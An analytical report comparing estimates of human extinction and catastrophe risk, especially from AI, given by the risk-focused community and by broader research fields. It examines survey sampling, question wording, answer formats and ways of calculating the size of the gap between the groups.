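# Catastrophe estimates from risk-focused communities compared with those from their broader fields

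## Background: the two groups and why their estimates might differ

People who work on preventing global catastrophes usually consider them more likely than researchers in the wider sciences do. The best-known example concerns artificial intelligence. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that work, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for AI causing an outcome of that kind.

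Specialists may give higher estimates because they have noticed something that others have missed. Alternatively, they may have become specialists only because they were already worried, in which case their higher estimates mostly reflect who chose to specialize.

### Who is in each group

The *risk-focused community* consists of people who chose to work on preventing global catastrophes, mostly at dedicated organisations. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes nearly the same population, made up of staff at institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, plus researchers elsewhere who deliberately steer their work towards these risks. The community is small. It is mostly based in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area and gets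 a disproportionate share of its money from very rich donors, as *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out. Cremer and Kemp mainly object that the field's values are unrepresentative, but the community's closeness also matters for its probability estimates, because people who share offices and funders hear each other's numbers.

The *broader field* is everyone actively researching the relevant science. For AI, that roughly means people who publish at the main machine learning conferences; for climate change, it means climate scientists. People can enter either profession without a view on human extinction, and many members have presumably never needed one.

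Governments listen to both groups. The risk-focused community supplies numbers that hardly anyone else tries to produce, and has become good at getting them heard. Cremer and Kemp note that a report by the UN Secretary-General took up the idea of existential risk, that Boris Johnson cited the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord while he was British prime minister, and that a London think-tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, channels the community's advice into the UK government. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh used Ord's overall figure of 1 in 6 in a Melbourne speech, according to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023). The broader field's claim to attention is that its members know the technology or the physical system at first hand. Grace and colleagues make this case for AI researchers, but warn that these researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

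### What the numbers measure

A *catastrophe* is an event that kills a stated share of humanity, usually at least 10% within five years. *Extinction* is the death of all humans, though some surveys also count a world with only a few thousand survivors as extinction. An *existential catastrophe* is extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, including *disempowerment*, in which some humans survive but humanity permanently loses control over its future.

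That last category, existential catastrophe, includes more than extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the idea in 2002, later listed four ways it could happen, one of which is that civilisation stops advancing and never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp object that this puts a billion peaceful years without much new technology in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers the simpler option of equating existential catastrophe with extinction but rejects it, partly because humanity is bound to end at some point anyway. Under a definition this broad, a person can assign a high probability to existential catastrophe while expecting few deaths.

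Most of the probabilities given in this area are *subjective probabilities*, which express how strongly a person believes that something will happen. Researchers can estimate a rough rate of asteroid impacts from past strikes, but there are no past human extinctions to count. Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should have no preference between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize for drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Such beliefs about extinction are hard to discipline, partly because a prize for predicting it would be hard to collect. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on existential hazards and found that 45%, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a specific model, dataset or analytical argument.

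Surveys summarize many people's estimates in one figure, such as the median or the mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted by size. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, so a few very high answers can pull it well above the median.

### Four sources of a gap

Members of a neighbourhood watch probably expect more burglaries than their neighbours do, and most of them joined because they already expected burglaries. This *selection effect* can be very strong. In an invented field of 1,000 researchers who all have the same evidence, 600 put the risk of disaster at 2%, 300 at 10% and 100 at 40%. If nobody in the lowest group moves into risk work, but 1% of the middle group and 30% of the highest group do, the risk group has 33 members and a median estimate of 40%. The remaining 967 researchers have a median of 2%. This twentyfold gap arises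 without anyone learning anything new.

Selection would make risk-focused communities more worried than average whether the risk is high or low, so it doesn't show that they are wrong. It also affects the broader field, since a person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a reason not to build it. Selection can act on numbers as well as people. Beard and colleagues mention an estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt that existential risk researchers cite widely, although volcanologists often consider it pessimistic and most other estimates are lower. The figure may have become popular because it was alarming.

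Expertise may also explain some of the difference, because studying a risk can change a person's estimate of it in either direction. If people in the risk-focused community raised their estimates because they worked through arguments that most scientists have never examined, then outsiders have a reason to move their own estimates closer. But people who study a risk for years inside a community also spend those years talking with others who have reached the same conclusion, which can shift their estimates too. Michael Aird, a researcher who collected published risk estimates, wrote in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* that merely knowing what Ord believed moved his own views significantly towards Ord's. He therefore asked people to share their "independent impressions" as well, meaning what they would believe if they set other people's opinions aside.

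Estimates might differ because some people have information that others lack. A restaurant cook who has watched the fridge fail every week has a reason to avoid the fish that diners don't have, however much they know about food poisoning. Unlike expertise, this information could be passed on in one sentence. The obvious candidates for having such information about catastrophic risks are staff at AI companies, who see models before the public does, and officials with access to secret intelligence on weapons programmes. Neither kind of access is specific to the risk-focused community, since plenty of engineers with no special interest in catastrophe see the same unreleased models.

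Finally, the groups may have answered different questions, in which case their numbers could differ even if they agree about the risks. For the 25% and 5% above, the summit's question covered every cause of disaster but stopped at 2100, while the researchers' question covered only AI and had no deadline. Including every cause would tend to raise the summit's estimate relative to the researchers', and stopping at 2100 would tend to lower it, so it isn't obvious whether matching the questions would widen or narrow the gap. Headlines add to the confusion by regularly reporting Ord's 1 in 6 probability of existential catastrophe as a 1 in 6 chance of extinction.

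These explanations can all be true, but they lead to different predictions. If the gap exists because the two groups are answering different questions, it should close when both answer the same one. If it comes from private information, disclosing that information should shrink it. If it comes from expertise, ordinary scientists who spend time on the arguments should end up with higher estimates. If selection explains most of it, members of the risk-focused community should already have had high estimates when they joined.

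### The early estimates, 2008 and 2020

Two sets of figures from the risk-focused side have had unusual influence. The older one comes from a conference on global catastrophic risks that the Future of Humanity Institute held in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100, at three levels of severity: at least a million dead, at least a billion dead, and extinction. The survey was informal, and the five-page report does not give the number of people who answered. The participants were not all specialists in catastrophic risk, but they were all willing to spend up to four days on the subject. The Oxford Martin School's notice of the conference (2008) describes scholars from many disciplines and experts on separate hazards.

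The newer set consists of Ord's personal estimates, published in *The Precipice* (2020), of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He asked readers to treat them as showing the right order of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which for AI means a range from about 3% to 30%. Aird (2020) lists both sets in his database.

| Hazard | Median at the 2008 conference: extinction before 2100 | Ord, 2020: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
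|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% ("superintelligent AI") | 1 in 10 ("unaligned AI") |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | not asked | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 5% | no separate figure |
| All causes | 19% | 1 in 6 (about 17%) |

The totals nearly agree, but they may not be independent. Ord worked at the institute that ran the conference, and Aird warns that people who publish such estimates have often seen one another's. The estimates for individual risks also agree less than the totals do. Ord counts other outcomes besides extinction and covers a slightly longer period, so his figures should be higher if the underlying beliefs were the same. His figure for nuclear war is instead ten times lower, which must reflect a real disagreement. He later gave a reason in *The Precipice Revisited*,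 saying that there is no scientifically known pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction. In the same talk he judged that nuclear risk had risen since he wrote the book, while climate risk had fallen because emissions had left the worst projected path and the most extreme warming looked less likely.

The estimates for nanotechnology are hard to compare. In 2008 the participants ranked weapons built with it level with superintelligent AI. In 2020 Ord put nanotechnology in a catch-all category, along with permanent dystopias and hostile aliens, and gave the whole category 1 in 50. Researchers may have learned something about nanotechnology in the meantime, or attention may simply have moved to AI.

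The 2008 estimates also depend heavily on the severity asked about. The survey's middle level was a billion deaths, about 15% of humanity at the time, which is close to the usual threshold for a catastrophe. For nuclear war, the median estimate was 10% at that level and 1% for extinction. For an engineered pandemic, the medians were 10% and 2%. For superintelligent AI, both were 5%, which suggests that respondents expected an AI that killed a billion people to go on to kill everyone. Comparing one group's estimate of catastrophe with another's estimate of extinction could therefore produce a tenfold gap on nuclear war, a fivefold gap on pandemics and none on AI, even if both groups held the same views as these respondents.

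Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had dropped blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and that would raise the medians. They also suspected unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more weight when its separate forms are listed. Beard and colleagues add that a conference survey can hardly guarantee independent answers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, still used the survey's 2% for engineered pandemics as one of three inputs to a calculation of what biosecurity spending is worth. They called the survey estimates highly subjective and unreliable, since nobody had corrected for who chose to respond or trained the respondents to judge probabilities well.

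It is unclear what "unaligned AI" covers in Ord's table, as Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*. The term might mean only systems that seize control against their makers' wishes, or it might also include growing dependence on machines and the deliberate misuse of obedient ones. If it has the narrower meaning, Ord's total for all risks from AI would be higher than 1 in 10. Aird also doubted that anyone could know such risks to within a factor of three.

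Neither set represents the whole community. The philosopher William MacAskill, a close colleague of Ord's, put existential risk this century at about 1%, according to Aird's database, compared with Ord's 17% for a similar period. For AI alone, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave an estimate of 50%. Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, estimated that failures to align AI reduce the expected value of the future by about 10%, but added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

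## Choosing the groups and matching the questions

Anyone comparing two groups' estimates should first find out whom each surveyor tried to reach. The list from which a surveyor draws respondents, called the *sampling frame*, limits whom the answers can represent, however many people reply. The next step is to compare the wording, because two well-chosen groups may still have answered different questions.

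### Where the respondents came from

In AI, the survey with the sampling frame closest to the whole field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The researchers' 5% median comes from the 2023 edition. For it, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 92% of these people, wrote to all of them, and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. Publishing at one of these venues was the only test of expertise, so a student with one paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and an engineer who builds large models at a company but never publishes isn't counted.

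This frame includes some of the risk-focused community, since safety researchers publish at the same conferences, but few of the respondents can be safety researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and presumably nearly every safety researcher would have said so.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, takes a different approach with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it has surveyed repeatedly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "carefully chosen panel of 339 experts". It has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people from policy organisations and think tanks. The institute sought prominent people, and 41 of the computer scientists are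 professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions. The policy group includes people from general think tanks such as Brookings and from organisations close to the risk-focused community, such as GovAI. A LEAP median therefore represents the view of prominent people who deal with AI in various ways, fewer than half of whom are computer scientists or work in industry.

Surveys of the risk-focused community usually start from a list compiled by hand, because no register of its members exists. Bensinger (2021), in *Existential risk from AI survey results*, questioned people working on long-term risks from AI and got 44 answers. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, and he acknowledged that his employer and his own high estimates might have influenced the people he asked. The 2026 summit drew its respondents from a guest list,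 and its organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. Other researchers could rebuild ESPAI's sampling frame from the published proceedings, but they have no such way to rebuild the summit's guest list, and inviting different people might have produced a different median.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its great advantage is that every group answered the same questions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that the tournament brought together experts on particular risks and *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods (here, up to about two years).

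Over four stages, the participants made initial forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. They received background material, wrote out their reasons and argued in written comments, often without knowing who was behind a username. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. XPT estimates therefore followed months of argument, whereas ESPAI respondents spent about 15 minutes on the whole survey.

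Accounts of the tournament differ on how many people were in each group. The tournament's report lists 169 forecasters, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. The experts comprised 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the introduction to the institute's own series of posts, swaps the totals, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. That must be a slip, because the five expert categories add up to 80. Grace and colleagues give 88 superforecasters, 15 general experts, and 59 experts in AI, nuclear and biological risk. The 88 is the number of superforecasters who answered the question on AI extinction. Those three fields had only 56 experts, so the 59 presumably includes some of the climate experts.

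The way the institute recruited its experts matters more than their number. It contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts classified them by publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. The institute offered places to those with the most expertise.

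The XPT's expert group mixed people from the risk-focused community with people from outside it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the risk-focused community's staff and money, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. An XPT "AI expert" may be a full-time safety researcher or a machine learning researcher who has barely thought about extinction, and the median combines them. The gap between experts and superforecasters is therefore not a measure of the gap between the risk-focused community and its broader field.

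The 15 general experts are the tournament's clearest sample of the risk-focused community, but they are too few to give a very precise median. Grace and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 14% around the experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100.

The tournament used identical questions, but its groups were mixed. Most comparisons therefore have to use the surveys, which had more clearly separated groups but different questions, and correct for the differences in wording.

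### What each survey asked

Two questions match if they agree on the outcome, the cause, the deadline, any conditions the respondent must assume, and the form of the answer. The table breaks down the main wordings by the first four. Words in quotation marks are the surveyors' own.

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | none named | "before 2100" | none |
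| ESPAI 2023, general version | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | "future AI advances" | none | none |
| ESPAI 2023, control version | same as the general version | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | none |
| ESPAI 2023, dated version | same as the general version | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | none |
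| ESPAI 2023, long-run impact | "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | high-level machine intelligence | "in the long run" | such machines will exist at some point |
| XPT, 2022 | extinction; separately, more than 10% of humans dying within five years | AI, and other causes in parallel questions | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | none |
| LEAP, 2026 | more than 10% of people dying within five years | AI; separately, any cause | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | slow or rapid AI progress by 2030 |
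| Safety researchers, 2021 | value of the future "drastically less than it could have been" | AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | none | none |

The summit's 25% and ESPAI's 5% come from questions that differ in both cause and deadline, though about a quarter of ESPAI's respondents saw a version with a date. Half saw the general version, and another quarter saw the control version. Nearly everyone also answered the question on long-run impact.

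Respondents can interpret "disempowerment" differently, even though the outcomes in the questions look alike. One summit attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% and saw a significant further chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another did not count any future in which human preferences kept a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third wondered how much control most people already have over their lives. ESPAI's question is also ambiguous. AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the reported probability is for literal extinction, and some respondents wrote in other disasters. LEAP's threshold is clearer but measures a different outcome. It would include a war or pandemic caused by AI that killed 15% of humanity, even if the survivors recovered completely, but not an AI takeover that killed no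 one.

Correcting for the cause requires knowing what share of a group's total is due to AI. The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 used a good method to find this share, asking the same people about both AI and all causes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* divides each respondent's estimate for AI by their estimate for all causes. The median expert attributed 67% of the total to AI if AI progress is rapid and roughly 30% if it is slow. With those shares, the summit's 25% would become about 17% or 7.5% for AI alone. This is rough, since the shares come from different people answering about mass death. Summit attendees, many of whom work on AI safety, would probably attribute more of their total to AI. Even 7.5% is above ESPAI's 5%.

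Careful matching still leaves some noise. The median answer was 5% for ESPAI's general question about extinction from AI advances and 10% for its version about losing control of AI systems. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so a consistent person can't give it a higher probability than the general question. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the two groups of respondents were probably similar. Perhaps naming a mechanism made disaster easier to imagine. A twofold difference between two surveys with different wordings is therefore weak evidence that their respondents disagree.

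### Conditions

For ESPAI's question on long-run impact, respondents had to assume that *high-level machine intelligence* will exist at some point. Grace and colleagues define this as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Comparing an answer with an unconditional estimate requires multiplying it by the probability that such machines will ever exist. A respondent who gives 5% for an extremely bad outcome assuming the machines exist, and 80% for their ever existing, has an unconditional estimate of 4%, plus whatever risk comes from less capable AI.

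Conditions make a bigger difference in LEAP. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, meaning AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median was 2% if progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant. Both numbers are conditional, so quoting the 10% alone as the panel's overall estimate would be misleading.

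Weighting the risk in each scenario by its probability gives a rough overall figure. In 2025 the panel's experts on average gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. This calculation mixes medians with averages and combines surveys taken months apart, so it gives only a plausible range for an unconditional answer.

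### Deadlines

A longer period gives a disaster more chances to happen. The simplest way to convert between periods is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If someone gives a probability *p* over *T* years, the chance of getting through all *T* years is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a shorter period of *t* years is that number raised to the power *t*/*T*. The probability over the shorter period is therefore

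1 − (1 − *p*)^(*t*/*T*).

The ESPAI question that set a time limit had a median answer of 5% over 100 years, or about 0.05% a year if the risk is constant. Respondents answered in 2023, 77 years before 2100. The chance of avoiding disaster for 77 years is 0.95^0.77, or about 0.961, which leaves a risk of about 3.9% by 2100.

Taking 77% of the original figure gives nearly the same result for small probabilities, but not for large ones. An estimate of 50% over 100 years converts to about 41% over 77 years, whereas taking 77% of it gives 38.5%.

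Most ESPAI respondents answered a question with no deadline, and the formula can't convert an estimate for all time. AI Impacts points out that a risk of at least 5% within a century implies a risk of at least 5% overall. The reverse doesn't follow, because someone could expect most of the danger to come after 2100. The version with a deadline is therefore the best match for the summit question, even though fewer people answered it.

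A constant yearly risk is a reasonable assumption for asteroid strikes, which are about as likely in one decade as in the next, but a poor one for AI. The AI systems that could cause extinction probably don't exist yet, so the risk should be low until someone builds them and perhaps high for a while afterwards. It could fall again if humanity gets through that period with reliable safeguards. A person who expects this pattern might put nearly all of a 5% risk over 100 years before 2100, so the converted estimate for 2100 should be close to 5%. If they expect the dangerous systems only after 2100, the estimate should be close to zero.

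AI researchers' forecasts don't settle which picture to use. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could do every *occupation* only by 2116. Although the two milestones sound almost the same, only the first date falls before 2100.

LEAP's experts evidently thought that, if AI progressed rapidly, the coming decades would be more dangerous than later ones. Their median estimates for an AI-related catastrophe in that case were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. A constant yearly risk that reached 10% by 2100 would reach only about 0.6% by 2030 and 3.4% by 2050.

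The difference in time horizons matters far less to the comparison between the summit and ESPAI than the mismatch in causes. On most plausible assumptions, cutting ESPAI's horizon to 2100 lowers its 5% estimate to between 3.9% and 5%, which widens the gap slightly.

### Percentages and odds

The largest known effect of wording in this area came from changing the format in which people gave their answers. As part of the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

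In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate extinction risks by filling in the X in "1-in-X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold drop.

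The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. It also doesn't show that the lower numbers are the respondents' real beliefs. Someone who thinks of extinction as "very unlikely" without having a number in mind may write 2% when the scale appears to run from 1 to 99, and 1 in 30 million after reading examples about lightning and presidents. Such a person probably doesn't have a more exact belief that either format could reveal.

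Critics of ESPAI have taken this result to mean that its 5% may represent a far smaller probability. AI Impacts has several replies. A respondent whose real guess was 0.0001% but who felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and those can't all be attempts to express a tiny fraction. If careful thought about small probabilities lowered people's estimates, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower numbers, but theirs were similar or somewhat higher. Finally, AI Impacts knows of only one observation of the effect, and even if others replicate it, they would still have to show that the odds format gives more reliable answers.

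The point about the distribution is the most convincing of these. The point about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The college graduates' median for extinction from all causes was exactly 5%, but the same population then gave 1 in 15 million, so they may not have been rounding at all. The weakness of the argument from careful thought is that people who already find a risk worrying tend to think about it more.

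Question format also affects the answers of AI researchers, though they work with numbers and should be less suggestible than the public. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how likely high-level machine intelligence was by certain years, and the other half in which year it would reach certain probabilities. The 50% date was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. A factor of two is large for a change that shouldn't matter, but it is far smaller than the factor of 600,000 among the public. The XPT did not repeat the odds experiment with experts or superforecasters. In a reply under the announcement, a member of the institute's staff guessed that both groups' answers would have changed less than the public's, in the experts' case because most of them already had considered views.

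If that is right, asking both groups for percentages doesn't fully remove the problem. People in the risk-focused community have often stated and defended a number before they are surveyed, so the format is unlikely to change it much. The scale is more likely to influence a machine learning researcher who has never thought about extinction. Percentages would then raise the broader field's estimates more than the community's, so the surveys would understate the gap.

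## Measuring the gap for AI

In most comparisons, the typical member of the risk-focused community rates the danger from AI three to five times as high as the typical AI researcher does. The size of the gap depends heavily on which surveys one picks. The lowest community median and the highest researcher median are both 10%, which leaves no gap, while the highest community median (30%) is fifteen times the lowest researcher median (2%).

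### Estimates from the risk-focused community

In August 2020, three researchers wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, either independently or at organizations such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 75 replied. Their published summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), is mostly about which kinds of AI disaster the respondents thought most likely, but a member of the team gave the overall figures in an online comment. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% at any time (mean 23%) and 5% within 50 years (mean 12%). The broad definition of such a catastrophe included misuse of AI, as well as futures in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential.

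Nine months later, Bensinger surveyed about 117 people in much the same community, and 44 answered. He asked how likely each of two problems was to make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% (mean about 30%) for too little technical safety research, and 30% (mean about 40%) for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended.

That 30% is three times the 2020 median of 10%, even though Bensinger's question was in one way narrower. The median respondent in 2020 attributed only half of the total risk to AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't want them to have, and the rest to war, misuse and other causes. Half of 10% is 5%, so the surveys may differ sixfold on the kind of failure Bensinger asked about, though multiplying medians gives only a rough figure.

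Part of the difference may come from who answered. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Bensinger's employer, made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. The median among MIRI staff in his survey was 70%, but leaving out them and everyone who named no employer lowers the overall median only from 30% to 26%. Bensinger also let people write any number, while the 2020 respondents chose from a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal.

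The wording probably mattered too, since some of Bensinger's respondents found it confusing. One didn't know whether "drastically less than it could have been" included a great future that could have been even better. Another answered 50% but said their answer would be about 15% under the most plausible narrow reading. Whatever the causes, two samples of the same community differed about as much as the community and the broader field usually do.

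Bensinger expected his colleagues to be more worried than they were. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his survey question about technical research. When he ran the survey, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) did. He attributed the shortfall partly to changes in the field. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar error in the XPT, where strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. A survey is therefore a better guide to what people in AI safety believe than an insider's impression.

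The most recent figures come from the 59 attendees of the February 2026 summit. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nobody answered below 5%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

### Estimates from AI researchers

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey sent in late 2019 to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and to people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. Across both groups, 373 people divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

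ESPAI 2023 offered the same five outcomes and also gave each respondent one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues and Grace and colleagues.

| Survey and question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, "extremely bad" outcome | 373 | 2% | 7% |
| ESPAI 2023, "extremely bad" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| ESPAI 2023, general version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
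| ESPAI 2023, control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| ESPAI 2023, dated version (100 years) | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 2019 median may be lower partly because the survey question described less capable machines. Zhang and colleagues asked about machines that beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas ESPAI's question describes machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

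The two types of ESPAI question gave similar medians but quite different means. Perhaps respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes assign less to the worst one. The choice of question therefore affects comparisons of means. The summit's 34% is 3.8 times the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes but only 2.1 times the mean for the general question.

### Calculating the gap

The version of the ESPAI question that includes a date is the best match for the summit's question. Its median answer was 5%, and the summit's was 25%, five times as high.

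This ratio is easy to understand, but it can make the same disagreement look large or modest, depending on whether one compares the probability of disaster or the probability of avoiding it. The summit's median for disaster is five times the researchers' (25% against 5%), while its median for avoiding disaster is about four fifths of theirs (75% against 95%).

Odds don't have this problem. The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The ratio of the odds is

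(0.25/0.75) ÷ (0.05/0.95) = 19/3 ≈ 6.3.

The odds ratio between estimates of 25% and 5% is 6.3, and using the odds of avoiding catastrophe instead gives the reciprocal. By Bayes' rule, a researcher at 5% should move to 25% only after seeing evidence that is 6.3 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. For small probabilities, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the probabilities, but the two diverge quickly as the estimates rise. Going from 50% to 90% multiplies the probability by 1.8 and the odds by nine.

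The ratio of the means is much smaller, about 2.4 (34.1/14.4). A minority of AI researchers gave very high answers, which pull their mean up to nearly three times their median, whereas the summit's mean is only 1.4 times its median.

The summit's question covered every cause, not just AI, and none of these ratios corrects for that. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from later effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. If AI accounts for two thirds of the summit's total, roughly as LEAP's experts thought under rapid progress, the ratio of the medians falls from 5 to about 3.3. If it accounts for 30%, as they thought under slow progress, the ratio falls to 1.5. Correcting only for the deadline, by cutting the researchers' 5% to 3.9%, raises the ratio from 5 to 6.4. The 1.5 is hard to believe for a group with so many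 AI safety workers. A ratio between three and six seems reasonable for these two groups.

The other community surveys can be paired with researcher surveys in the same way. The 2020 survey is closest in time to the 2019 one. Bensinger's question about AI systems not doing what people intended is closest in meaning to the control version of ESPAI's question.

| Risk-focused community | AI researchers | Medians | Ratio of medians | Ratio of odds | Ratio of means |
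|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 10% and 2% | 5 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Bensinger, 2021 | ESPAI 2023, control version | 30% and 10% | 3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Summit, 2026 | ESPAI 2023, dated version | 25% and 5% | 5 | 6.3 | 2.4 |

The agreement between the rows is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wording differs within every pair and, in two pairs, the estimates were made more than two years apart. For instance, the 2020 survey counted the misuse of AI and wasted potential, while the 2019 survey gave researchers "human extinction" as the example of an extremely bad outcome.

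### Asking several groups the same question

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided differences in wording by sending the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". They also asked how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching that level.

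| Group | Answers | "Extremely good" (mean) | "Extremely bad" (mean) | Far superhuman machines within 30 years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 60% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% | 50% |
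| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 6% | 55% |

The AGI attendees' mean for existential catastrophe was three times that of the most-cited researchers. But the attendees are an imperfect stand-in for the risk-focused community. One of the two conferences was about the risks of general AI, but only seven people attended just that one. According to Müller and Bostrom, the vast majority of the attendees did technical work, and they were committed to the view that the field should return to the goal of general intelligence. Many of the people who gave the highest estimates of catastrophe were therefore trying to build general AI.

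These attendees also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome than the most-cited researchers did. They put the combined probability of the best and worst outcomes at 52%, compared with 28% for the most-cited researchers. They were also much more confident that far superhuman machines would soon follow. Part of the threefold gap therefore came from disagreement about how powerful AI would become. The rest came from disagreement about whether powerful AI would turn out badly. The bad outcome made up 46% of the probability that AGI attendees gave to extreme outcomes, compared with 29% for the most-cited researchers.

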